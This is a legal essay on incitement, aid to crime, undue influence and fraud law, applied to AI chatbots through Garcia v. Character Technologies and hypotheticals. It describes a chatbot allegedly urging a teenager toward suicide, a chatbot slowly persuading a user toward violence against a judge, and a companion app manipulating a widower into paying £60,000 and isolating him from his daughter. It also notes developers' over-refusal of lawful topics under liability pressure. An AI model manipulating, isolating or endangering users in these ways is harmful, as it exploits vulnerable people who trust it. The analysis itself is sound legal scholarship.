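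Justice Kagan accepted that a threat does harm whatever the sender was thinking. The fault requirement exists to protect other speakers. People who are unsure where the legal line lies, or who fear a court's mistake or the cost of a lawyer, may keep quiet about things they have every right to say, which lawyers call a chilling effect. If the state must prove fault, honest speakers have less to fear, though some people who send frightening messages will go free.

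Recklessness is not enough to hold a speaker liable for incitement. Kagan wrote that the earlier decisions require a specific intent, presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge. She explained that incitement is often only "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy, and that for much of the 20th century the Court had failed to protect people who advocated law-breaking. Threats are further from politics, so people who make them need less protection.

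### Instructions for murder

Speech that explains how to commit a crime gets less protection than speech that argues for committing it. The trial judge in the case about the murder manual *Hit Man* treated the book as advocacy and dismissed the claims of the victims' families. The killer, James Perry, had bought the book a year before the killings, and the judge found no command in it to kill immediately, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

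A federal appeals court disagreed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Incorporated* (1997). It held that imminence matters only when the law restricts advocacy. The families alleged that the publisher had helped a murderer, and people who help with a murder are liable even if they give that help in print. The court relied on cases about tax protesters, who are free to tell a meeting that income tax is unfair but can go to prison for showing the audience how to fill in false returns, even if their political beliefs are sincere.

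The judges recognised that this reasoning could endanger ordinary publishers, since criminals can also learn from chemistry textbooks and detective novels. They suggested that the First Amendment might sometimes require proof that a publisher intended to help criminals, not just that it could foresee misuse. The court added that even without Paladin's concession, a jury could have inferred intent from the book's stated purpose, its enthusiasm for murder and how the company marketed it.

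Under this approach, a chatbot engages in advocacy if it argues that violence against landlords is justified, but gives aid if it tells a user who wants to kill his landlord how to get past the man's burglar alarm. In the second case, a delay of several months before the attack would not protect the developer, but the need to prove intent might.

### Incitement in English and international law

English law can punish encouragement of violence even when the violence is not imminent. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, directly or indirectly. Praise for a past attack can be enough, if the audience could reasonably infer that they should copy it. The publisher must intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about doing so, but the prosecution does not have to show that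 anyone was encouraged. Speech like Brandenburg's, which was vague about who would do what and when, would carry much more legal risk under a statute like this.

International criminal law also punishes some incitement that has no effect. The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers "direct and public incitement" to genocide, and in *Prosecutor v. Akayesu* (1998) the UN tribunal for Rwanda held that this crime is complete even if nobody acts on the speech. Jean-Paul Akayesu, mayor of the Rwandan commune of Taba, had urged a crowd in April 1994 to unite against the accomplices of the enemy. The tribunal found that his listeners understood this as a call to kill Tutsi, and that he knew they would. A speaker can therefore incite genocide directly without using the word "kill", as long as the audience understands what he means.

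*Nahimana* (2007) limited the crime of directly inciting genocide. Two of the defendants had helped to found the radio station RTLM, which broadcast hatred of Tutsi. The appeal judges agreed that the station had incited ethnic hatred in the first three months of 1994, but they were satisfied that it had directly incited genocide only for its broadcasts after 6 April, when the mass killing began. On this reasoning, when broadcasters prepare an audience for genocide over many months, only the last stage counts as incitement to it.

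The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN's human rights office adopted in 2012, deals with the wider category of incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Under Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states must prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to such incitement. (The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to protect free speech.) The Plan is not binding. It recommends that courts consider six factors before treating a statement as criminal:

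- the social and political context
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- whether the speaker intended to incite the audience against a group
- the content and form of the speech
- how far the speech spread
- how likely it was to cause harm, and how soon

A sentence that is harmless in a student's seminar paper could be criminal if a popular general said it on national radio a week after an assassination. The Plan still requires intention, and recklessness is not enough. But imminence is only part of one of its six factors, whereas under *Brandenburg* a lack of imminence is enough to protect the speaker.

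### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All these rules were written for human speakers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was one of the first American courts to have a chance to decide whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. According to the court's order, Megan Garcia of Florida alleged that her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023.

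Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. Many of the app's characters insisted they were real people. He gave up basketball and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he could come home right then. The chatbot urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

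Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier developed similar technology. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, it argued that judges had consistently used the First Amendment to reject claims that blamed media companies for a suicide or a killing. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California court rejected a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a young man to take his own life. It applied *Brandenburg* and found that the song was neither intended nor likely to cause a listener's immediate suicide.

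On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot) are speech, as Brittain (2025) reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son*. She also allowed the product liability claims where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

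Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech. According to a news report carried by Middle Tennessee State University, she said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage", but accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive it. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

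If the chatbot's last message was ordinary speech, Garcia might have had to satisfy *Brandenburg*, as the family in *McCollum* had to. She would probably have failed, because a plea to come home does not explicitly mention death, and it would be very hard to prove that anyone at the company meant it to refer to death. If the app was a defective product, she would not have had to prove that anyone intended harm.

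*McCollum* is also a weaker precedent for chatbots than the company suggested. Osbourne recorded the same words for every listener and knew nothing about the young man who heard them, but a chatbot's user has often just told it how he feels.

### Readers' rights and nervous speakers

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should protect what AI systems produce, partly because users have constitutional rights even though the programs do not. The classic precedent for readers' rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened Americans' right to receive the material, whatever rights the foreign senders had. Someone who asks a chatbot for the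 best case against a war has much the same interest as those readers.

In a brief in *Garcia*, the digital rights group EFF argued that if chatbot output had no protection at all, a government could ban chatbots that criticised it. That is a good reason to give the output some protection. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued on the other side that the output is not speech because it comes from statistical methods and lacks human intent and expressive purpose. That may mean a chatbot is not a speaker, but it does not follow that a government should be free to decide which chatbots people may read.

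But readers' rights do not settle how much fault a victim must prove. According to *Counterman*, the law requires fault so that nervous speakers won't censor themselves. A chatbot does not fear being sued, so a court could stop the government from censoring chatbots and still apply an objective standard when one urges a user to attack somebody. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin favour objective standards for AI more generally.

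Fear of liability can make developers cautious, even if chatbots have no such fear. A company facing large damages might make its system refuse to discuss euthanasia, guerrilla warfare or the history of terrorism, and its users would lose information they have a right to receive. A large company with paying customers is less likely than a lone pamphleteer to give up a whole subject, but it loses little by refusing where few customers would complain. The risk is greater under a broad rule. A company can obey a narrow rule against urging a user to commit a specific act of violence without avoiding the subject of violence, but it would find that harder under a general duty not to influence anyone harmfully.

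### Section 230 and the radicalisation suits

Social media companies have another defence, which may not help chatbot developers. Under section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a call to violence on Facebook, a victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

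Families of people killed in racist attacks have tried to get around this rule by suing over the algorithms that choose what each user sees. In 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a black church in Charleston, South Carolina. The daughter of one victim alleged that Facebook had radicalised him by showing him ever more extreme material to keep him on the site. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of her suit. The court held that section 230 barred her state-law injury claims because arranging other people's posts is part of a publisher's work, much as a newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page. It also found that she had not alleged enough facts to connect Roof's use of Facebook with the murders.

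A New York appeal court reached the same result in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), by three votes to two. In 2022 a gunman had killed ten black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. The families sued several internet companies, alleging that they had designed their platforms to be addictive and that this had drawn him into white supremacist material. The majority thought section 230 protected the companies if their algorithms only passed on other people's content. If the recommendations were the companies' own expression, as a federal court had held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the majority thought the First Amendment protected them. The dissenting judges thought the families were complaining about the design of a product, which neither rule protected. Because two judges dissented on a point of law, the families had a right to appeal to the state's highest court.

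A chatbot developer cannot easily use the first half of the majority's argument, because Section 230 covers information provided by someone else and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Justice Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that the statute would not protect text written by an AI system, and Character Technologies did not rely on it when asking Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. Section 230 might still protect the developer when its chatbot only quotes a web page. Otherwise the developer has to rely on the second half of the argument, and *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

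Causation may be easier to prove in a case against a chatbot than in one against a platform. The gunman in a platform case has usually read thousands of posts by hundreds of people, and it is hard to show which posts influenced him. Chat logs record what one system told one person and what he replied, though they cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot.

### Slow persuasion

The imminence requirement reflects a belief that argument can counter harmful speech. Justice Brandeis wrote in 1927 that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". A week between a rally and a planned riot gives opponents time to answer the speaker and the crowd time to calm down.

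Time may strengthen a chatbot's influence on someone who talks to it alone every night. Over six months, a system might persuade a bitter man that a local judge is corrupt, that no court will ever remove her, and that people in history have been right to use violence against such officials. Nobody else knows about the conversation, so nobody answers the system's arguments. If it never names a day or asks him to do anything, each message would be, under *Hess*, at most advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time. The incitement test could apply if the system finally told him to go to the judge's house now, but most of the persuasion would already have happened.

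This gap is hard to close without losing the speech that *Brandenburg* protects. A student asking whether it would have been right to assassinate Hitler needs some of the same arguments, as does a campaigner who wants the case for blocking a road. People who changed unjust laws have often spent years persuading others to break them. A rule against any argument that might eventually contribute to a crime would have silenced many of these people.

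Because the First Amendment restricts only governments, a private developer may hold its own system to a stricter standard than a legislature could impose on a pamphleteer. It could drop the imminence requirement and, borrowing from the Rabat Plan, consider how much the user trusts the system, what he has revealed about his state of mind, and whether the system keeps returning to the subject unprompted. These questions would distinguish the student from the bitter man fairly well, but answering them would require judgement, and the Plan does not specify how much weight each factor should carry.

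Reach, another of the Plan's factors, is difficult to apply to a chatbot. Unlike a radio station, a chatbot addresses one person at a time, so a private conversation would probably not count as "public" incitement under the Genocide Convention. Yet the same model could make the same argument privately to a million people. A developer could find such a pattern by looking across its users' conversations, but a court with only one victim's transcript could not.

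## Undue influence in relationships of trust

A person can gain influence over another slowly, by becoming a trusted adviser, whereas a speech that incites a riot works within minutes. English courts have dealt with influence gained through trust for more than two centuries, under the equitable doctrine of undue influence. In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a woman wanted to recover property she had given, while widowed, to a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon said the question was not whether she knew what she was doing but "how the intention was produced".

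### How the burden of proof shifts

The modern procedure comes from *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals. In each case, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said she had signed under his undue influence.

Lord Nicholls explained that whoever alleges undue influence has to prove it, but that a court can normally infer it from two facts unless the stronger party produces good evidence that the choice was free. One is that the weaker party placed trust and confidence in the stronger party, or came under their control. The other is that the transaction "calls for explanation", because ordinary motives do not readily account for it.

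Suppose an elderly aunt has let her nephew run her bank account for three years, and then sells him a £300,000 house for £100,000. Once she proves that she trusted him and that the price was low, he has to explain the sale. He might produce a letter from her own solicitor recording that she knew what the house was worth and wanted to reward him for looking after her. Without evidence like that, he will probably lose the house, even if she cannot point to any threat or lie. If he had paid £295,000, he would not have to explain the sale, and she would have to prove what he did to make her sell.

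Trust alone is not enough for the law to presume undue influence. Lord Nicholls reasoned that the law would deserve ridicule if it applied the presumption to every birthday present from a child to a parent. The worse a transaction is for the person who placed the trust, the stronger the explanation needed to rebut the presumption.

In some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law conclusively presumes that influence existed, so the weaker party does not have to prove trust. The stronger party can still show that the choice was free. The presumption does not cover husband and wife, since wives often give their husbands large benefits out of affection. A wife's guarantee of her husband's overdraft does not usually call for explanation, because the family may live on what his business earns.

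Lawyers call this route "presumed" undue influence, as opposed to "actual" undue influence, where the claimant proves improper pressure directly. If the nephew had threatened every night to put his aunt in a home unless she signed, she could take the direct route, and she could win even if he had paid a fair price. Lord Clyde disliked the labels because they confuse what a claimant must prove with how she proves it. In his view, a claimant who succeeds by either route has proved that undue influence really occurred.

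### Recipients who did nothing wrong

The requirement of a suspicious transaction goes back to *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), which Allen (2022) describes in detail in a study of the same name. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in London in 1870. She took a vow of poverty, promised to obey the superior, Miss Skinner, and gave her large sums of money and railway stock. The sisterhood spent much of what she gave on the poor. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and sued six years later to recover her gifts.

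Under the modern procedure, Miss Allcard's vow of obedience and Miss Skinner's religious authority would establish the influence. The gift would call for explanation because it was almost everything Miss Allcard owned. Miss Skinner would then have to show that Miss Allcard chose freely, which would be difficult because the sisterhood's rules barred members from seeking outside advice without the superior's consent. The Court of Appeal held that Miss Skinner had not rebutted the presumption of undue influence, but Miss Allcard still lost because she had waited too long to sue after leaving the sisterhood.

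The judges reached this view of the gifts although they found that nobody had put unfair pressure on her and that Miss Skinner had gained nothing personally. Lord Justice Lindley gave the practical reason that influence of this kind operates in private and its use can be impossible to prove, so the courts require proof that it was not used. Lord Justice Cotton relied on policy, saying that the court steps in to stop people abusing such relationships, whether or not the particular recipient did anything wrong.

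Lord Nicholls gave a different reason in 2001. He described the presumption as an inference that the stronger party had put his own interests first and behaved unfairly. On that account, a recipient who can prove she behaved well should keep the gift, whereas her good behaviour is irrelevant on Cotton's account.

In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), the Court of Appeal followed Cotton. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone and had trouble walking. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him clinging to the railings outside a supermarket, took him home, and then shopped and cooked for him. In 1999, from a hospital bed, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the proceeds of £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets. The trial judge found that the idea was entirely Pritler's and that he had been thinking about it for almost a year.

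Pritler died soon afterwards, and a cousin sued on behalf of his estate. The Court of Appeal cancelled the gift. Pritler had taken no advice, and nobody had told him how much he was giving in total or that cashing in the investments would bring a tax bill of nearly £50,000. Mrs Osborn had lied to the family's solicitor about which papers she held, but Sir Martin Nourse said the gift would have failed even if her conduct had been blameless. Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook on what a recipient has to disprove: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." In another case, the recipient stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing but lost on the same principle, according to Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*.

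The result in *Hammond* seems right, but mainly because Pritler did not know what he was giving away. If he had known the figures and still wanted Mrs Osborn to have the money, a court seems to have less reason to prefer three cousins to the neighbour who looked after him. Under Ward's principle, she would still have to prove that his decision was independent of her, which is difficult when he made it out of gratitude to her.

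### High pressure without trust

American courts also apply the doctrine to people who have no relationship of trust. One example is *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1966. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He alleged that the district superintendent and the principal of his school came to his flat when he had not slept for 40 hours, told him they had his best interests at heart, and said there was no time to see a lawyer. According to Odorizzi, they also said that nobody would hear about the arrest if he resigned at once, but that otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicise it. He signed a resignation, and the district refused to take him back after the charges were dropped a month later.

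The court found no duress, because the officials had a legal right to start dismissal proceedings, and no relationship of trust, because an employer and an employee negotiating his departure each look after themselves. But it held that he could sue for undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". He needed to show that he was unusually susceptible and that the pressure was excessive. The court listed seven signs of excessive pressure:

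- raising the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing at once
- dwelling on the dangers of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of any adviser on that person's side
- telling the person there is no time to consult one

No single sign proves undue influence, but several together may be enough. In a Michigan case that the court cited, an estate agent and four companions woke a landowner at one in the morning to get her to sign a commission agreement, and told her the sale of land for an airport would collapse if she waited until daylight. By contrast, a shopper who buys an unfashionable dress cannot cancel the sale because the saleswoman pressed her to buy it. The court thought Odorizzi would probably have had no complaint if the superintendent had called him to his office, explained the options and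 let him sleep on it.

California has since written a broader definition into its law on the abuse of elderly and dependent adults. Section 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. A court must consider the victim's vulnerability, including isolation, emotional distress and dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of it. It must also consider the influencer's apparent authority, their tactics and the fairness of the outcome, though an unfair outcome alone does not prove undue influence. The listed tactics include using affection and controlling the victim's contact with other people.

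The statutory list suits slow persuasion much better than the seven signs in *Odorizzi*, which describe sudden pressure. Mrs Osborn's kindness would match none of the first five signs, and a companion chatbot can persuade someone without hurrying them.

### Independent advice and the duty of banks

The stronger party has to prove that the choice was free, so anyone who expects a large benefit from a trusting person has a reason to send that person to an outside adviser first. The adviser does not have to approve of the transaction. The House of Lords held that a wife may make a financially unwise decision, and that a solicitor should normally give his opinion and leave the choice to her. Lord Nicholls warned that even after advice, someone can fully understand a gift and still be acting under another person's influence, so the court has to decide whether the advice freed them from it.

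Banks need a more predictable rule, since they cannot know what a husband said to his wife at home. Under *Etridge*, a bank is "put on inquiry" whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and their relationship is not commercial. If a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts, the bank must write to her directly, ask her to choose a solicitor, give the solicitor the financial details and obtain written confirmation that he has advised her. It does not have to investigate whether the husband used undue influence. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, warn her in plain language that she could lose her home, and tell her that the decision is hers alone. If the bank skips these steps and the husband did use undue influence, she can have the guarantee set aside.

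The wives' lawyers told the House of Lords that such legal advice was often a charade. Lord Nicholls agreed that its quality was the most disturbing feature of some of the cases, but he still allowed the same solicitor to act for both spouses, largely to save money. The procedure does much more to protect a wife who has misunderstood the loan than one who is afraid of her husband. Lord Bingham accepted that the risk of coercion would remain, but thought it low enough for banks to go ahead.

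In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court had to decide when a joint loan triggers these steps. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she met Mr Bishop in 2011, but she had savings and owned a home with no mortgage. He persuaded her to exchange them for a property he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged it for £384,000. The bank believed most of the money was for their joint purposes, but knew £39,500 would pay off his car loan and credit card. The relationship ended, the payments fell behind and the bank sued for possession.

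A county court judge found that Bishop had used undue influence. Three courts nevertheless ruled for the bank, because the loan as a whole looked like joint borrowing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. It held that a bank must follow the *Etridge* steps if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan goes to pay one borrower's own debts, as about a tenth of this loan did. Lady Simler rejected a test of fact and degree because a bank cannot measure how much influence one partner has over the other. A bank can see from the paperwork whose debts the loan will pay, and the legal advice that the steps require costs little.

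### Influence over wills

English courts do not presume undue influence when someone challenges a will. The challenger has to prove coercion, and a trusted carer who inherits everything does not have to justify the inheritance under this doctrine. California long had a similar rule. Its Supreme Court said that even strong general influence was not enough unless someone had used it directly to procure the will. One justification is that people naturally leave their property to those they trust most, so a presumption would cast suspicion on many ordinary families. But coercion is especially hard to prove in these cases because the main witness, the person who made the will, is dead.

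In May 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended allowing courts to infer undue influence over a will if the evidence gave reasonable grounds to suspect it. This would help a family whose father had cut them out in favour of a carer who arranged the will and kept visitors away. It would also make it easier for disappointed relatives to threaten to sue a carer who had only been kind. To prevent that, judges would have to insist on more evidence than the size of the legacy.

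### Hart on excuses

H. L. A. Hart, whose account of causation depended on free and informed acts, noticed that mistake, coercion and insanity can excuse a crime and can also invalidate a gift, a contract or a marriage. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, he explained the similarity by describing law as a "choosing system". People use gifts and contracts to make the courts carry out their wishes. If someone acts under undue influence, without calmly thinking out what they want, enforcing the transaction does not give effect to a real choice. Criminal excuses serve a related purpose, since they let people avoid punishment by choosing to obey the law. A person liable to prison for every accident would have far less control over their own future.

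Hart offered this as an alternative to Jeremy Bentham's view that the law excuses people whom threats cannot influence, because punishing them would be useless. Hart replied that punishing them might still deter others, including criminals who hope to fake an excuse. If the law excuses them anyway, the reason must be fairness to the individual.

The parallel has limits. If Miss Skinner had told Miss Allcard to steal for the sisterhood, Miss Allcard would have been guilty of theft, because the English defence of duress requires a threat of death or serious injury. Hart's essay suggests this is because courts are more cautious about excuses based on a weakened will than about those based on ignorance, since a weakened will is harder to prove. A mistake about undue influence also usually does less harm in a dispute over a gift, where the recipient loses a windfall, than in a criminal trial,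 where an offender may escape punishment for harming someone else.

### Is the doctrine too vague and paternalistic?

Lord Nicholls said that influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will", and that nobody could be more precise, which leaves a great deal to the judge. Allen complains that courts have never properly explained when religious influence becomes undue, although every religion influences its followers. In *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna* (2002), a New South Wales court cancelled a follower's gift of her family home, which she had made after reading scripture about giving. Members of the community had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. Refusing the gift may have been the only further step open to them.

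Defenders of the doctrine can answer that it usually undoes a transaction and does not punish anyone. Lord Justice Bowen wrote in *Allcard* that the rule limits what the recipient may keep, not what the donor may do. A follower who recovers her house can still give it away again after taking advice. A judge can therefore act on a vaguer standard than a criminal trial would allow.

This answer is good in most cases but incomplete. A recipient may have spent the money in good faith, and a donor who has died, like Pritler, cannot make the gift again. California's elder-abuse law also lets victims claim damages, which can cost an influencer more than returning the property.

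France has made a form of undue influence a crime. A law of 10 May 2024, aimed at cults, punishes anyone who places or keeps a person in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". The offence requires serious or repeated pressure, or techniques likely to impair the person's judgement. The pressure or techniques must seriously damage the person's health or lead them to an act or omission that seriously harms them. The maximum sentence is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000, rising to five years and €750,000 if the victim is a minor or the offender acts online. An older offence covered people who exploited someone already in such a state.

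No gift or contract is necessary, so the offence could apply to a healer who persuades a follower to abandon cancer treatment. It is narrower than the English doctrine in one respect, because it requires serious harm. But "techniques likely to impair judgement" could describe much advertising. The English doctrine can also be defended on the ground that it punishes nobody, which is not true of an offence that carries a prison sentence.

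### A companion chatbot

Imagine that Walter, a widower of 74, has talked to a companion app every evening for a year. He asks it about his pension, his pills and whether to answer his daughter's messages. One night the chatbot tells him that a lifetime membership costs £60,000 and would mean they never had to part. He pays with most of his savings. The chatbot cannot own money, so he would sue the company that received it. (If the chatbot lied about the membership, he might also have a claim for misrepresentation.)

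Walter would have to prove a relationship of trust, because a chatbot and its user are not on the list of special relationships. Long hours of conversation would not be enough, since people also spend long hours on card games without trusting them for advice. Better evidence would be that he followed the chatbot's advice about his pension, stopped consulting anyone else and told it that he could not manage without it. The company could reply that it only sells subscriptions, and that even a bank does not normally owe its customers this kind of duty. Lord Nicholls accepted that a bank might owe it in exceptional cases, and said that the doctrine also protects vulnerable people from exploitation. The company's reply would be weak if it had designed the chatbot to be its users' closest confidant.

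A subscription of £10 a month calls for no explanation, but a payment of £60,000 does. Repeated small payments are harder to assess. If Walter spent £25 a night on virtual gifts for the chatbot, each purchase would look like ordinary entertainment, but after two years he would have spent more than £18,000. A court should consider the total, much as the Court of Appeal treated four cheques to Mrs Osborn as one gift.

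The company would then have to show that he chose freely. A message reminding him that he is talking to software would prove little, because he probably knew that already and his problem is lack of independence. Independent advice would mean a conversation with somebody who has no stake in the sale, knows what he can afford and tells him he may refuse. The companion should not take part, for the same reason that a solicitor sees a wife without her husband. A second chatbot from the same company would not be independent. One from an unconnected company might be, if it were given the facts, though English judges have so far had human advisers in mind.

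This procedure has a large advantage in cases about AI because Walter would not need to show that anyone at the company meant to exploit him. A developer could also build the safeguard into the product. *Waller-Edwards* suggests using a simple trigger. For example, the app could refuse to accept more than a fixed sum from a user until he has taken outside advice. A developer can see much more of the relationship than a bank can, so it could instead try to detect which users have become dependent. That would be more accurate, but the company would have to analyse intimate conversations for signs of weakness, and the results would be just as useful for selling things.

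Cancelling a transaction helps only when there is something to give back. A judge could order the company to return Walter's £60,000, but could not restore his old opinion of his daughter if the chatbot had turned him against her. Votes are even harder to undo, because the ballot is secret and the count is final. AI systems can change opinions without the user noticing. Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* describes an experiment by Cornell computer scientists with an AI writing assistant trained to favour certain opinions. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards.

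The shifting burden also works badly for beliefs. A gift of someone's life savings is unusual enough to need explaining, but people change their political views for all sorts of ordinary reasons, and the persuader may receive nothing that a court could trace. A court that required a voter to account for his opinions would be a greater threat to his independence than most chatbots. (EU law approaches the problem differently, through rules on AI systems that exploit vulnerable people.)

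The judges objected to the sisterhood's ban on outside advice, and a developer could apply the same objection to influence over beliefs by forbidding its system to discourage users from consulting other people. If the chatbot told Walter not to discuss the election with his daughter because she would only confuse him, it would break that rule, however good its political arguments were. Nobody would have to decide how Walter ought to vote in order to apply the rule.

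## Fraud and misleading statements

A court can cancel a gift for undue influence even if nobody lied to the giver. A victim who was lied to may also be able to sue for damages in the tort of deceit. The claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and intended the claimant to act on it, and that the claimant did act on it and suffered a loss. According to Maitland Chambers' *ECO3 Capital Ltd & Ors v Ludsin Overseas Ltd* (2013), which summarises an English appeal, "intention to deceive" is only another way of describing the two mental elements, which are knowledge or recklessness about the falsehood and the intention that the claimant act on it.

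A person who lies can commit fraud without wanting to hurt anyone. In *Polhill v Walter* (1832), a man accepted a bill of exchange on a merchant's behalf, claiming an authority he knew he lacked. He expected the merchant to approve and pay, but the merchant refused, and the court held the man liable for fraud.

### The honest directors

The leading English case on the state of mind required for fraud is *Derry v Peek* (1889). In 1883 the directors of a Plymouth tramway company told investors that an Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses. In fact the company also needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their statement. The House of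 Lords reversed that decision because the directors had honestly believed their statement.

"Reckless" here has the narrow meaning of not caring whether a statement is true. The directors' barrister distinguished this from carelessness that leads to an untrue statement. A salesman who misreads a brochure is only careless, but one who makes up a figure commits fraud. A judge may still treat the unreasonableness of a claimed belief as evidence that the speaker didn't hold it. Parliament found the result too lenient for company directors, and in 1890 it made them liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

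Lord Halsbury also doubted that Peek had relied on the statement. He did not think anyone could analyse his own mind well enough to know which fact in a prospectus had made him buy. Courts reduce this difficulty by requiring only that the lie was one real reason among others. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a man lent money to a company partly because its directors had lied about their plans and partly because of his own mistake about the security for the loan. He won. (In *Basic v. Levinson*, the U.S. Supreme Court let investors rely on the market price instead of the statement itself.)

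A victim's decision to act on a lie does not break the chain of causation, because the lie kept the decision from being informed. English courts hold liars liable even for losses that nobody could have foreseen. In *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a firm bought shares in the company Ferranti after a broker lied about rival bidders. The shares then collapsed because of an unrelated fraud against Ferranti, and the House of Lords let the firm recover that loss from those responsible for the broker's lie.

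### Half-truths, silence and sales talk

A persuader can deceive people with accurate figures. In 1928 the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company issued a prospectus that listed the dividends it had paid since 1911, and readers concluded that it was making money. The prospectus left out that the company had made trading losses for years and was paying dividends out of reserves from the First World War. The company's chairman, Lord Kylsant, went to prison for 12 months. The appeal court held in *R v Kylsant* (1932) that a document can be false because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

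Saying nothing is usually lawful. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats believing they were last year's, and the seller knew they were new. The judges thought the seller had no duty to correct a mistake he had not caused. But someone who has made a true statement must correct it if it becomes false before the other person acts on it. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice said truthfully that it earned £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and most of his patients had gone by the time the buyers signed. The buyers could cancel the purchase because he had not told them.

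Courts generally treat opinions differently from statements of fact, but an opinion can imply facts when the speaker knows more than the listener. In *Bisset v Wilkinson* (1927), a seller of land in New Zealand estimated that it could carry 2,000 sheep. The buyer knew that nobody had run it as a sheep farm, so the estimate was only an opinion. In *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), sellers described their tenant as "most desirable" although he was paying his rent late and under pressure. The description was a misrepresentation, because a landlord who praises a tenant implies that he knows facts to support the praise.

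Vague boasting, which lawyers call puffery, rarely leads to liability. In 2000 an American federal appeals court considered Pizza Hut's challenge to the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court found the slogan too general to test by itself, but misleading alongside advertisements that compared the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the comparison mattered to customers.

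### When a lie is a federal crime

A person who uses interstate communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences faces up to 20 years in prison under the federal wire fraud statute. Prosecutors must prove intent to defraud, but not that the scheme succeeded.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) limited what the federal wire fraud statute protects. Louis Ciminelli, who ran a construction company, had helped write bidding criteria that all but guaranteed his company a $750 million project in Buffalo. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the organisation running the bidding of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The Court unanimously reversed his conviction because the statute protects only property, and information of that kind is not property. If it were, Justice Thomas wrote, almost any deceptive act could be a federal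 crime.

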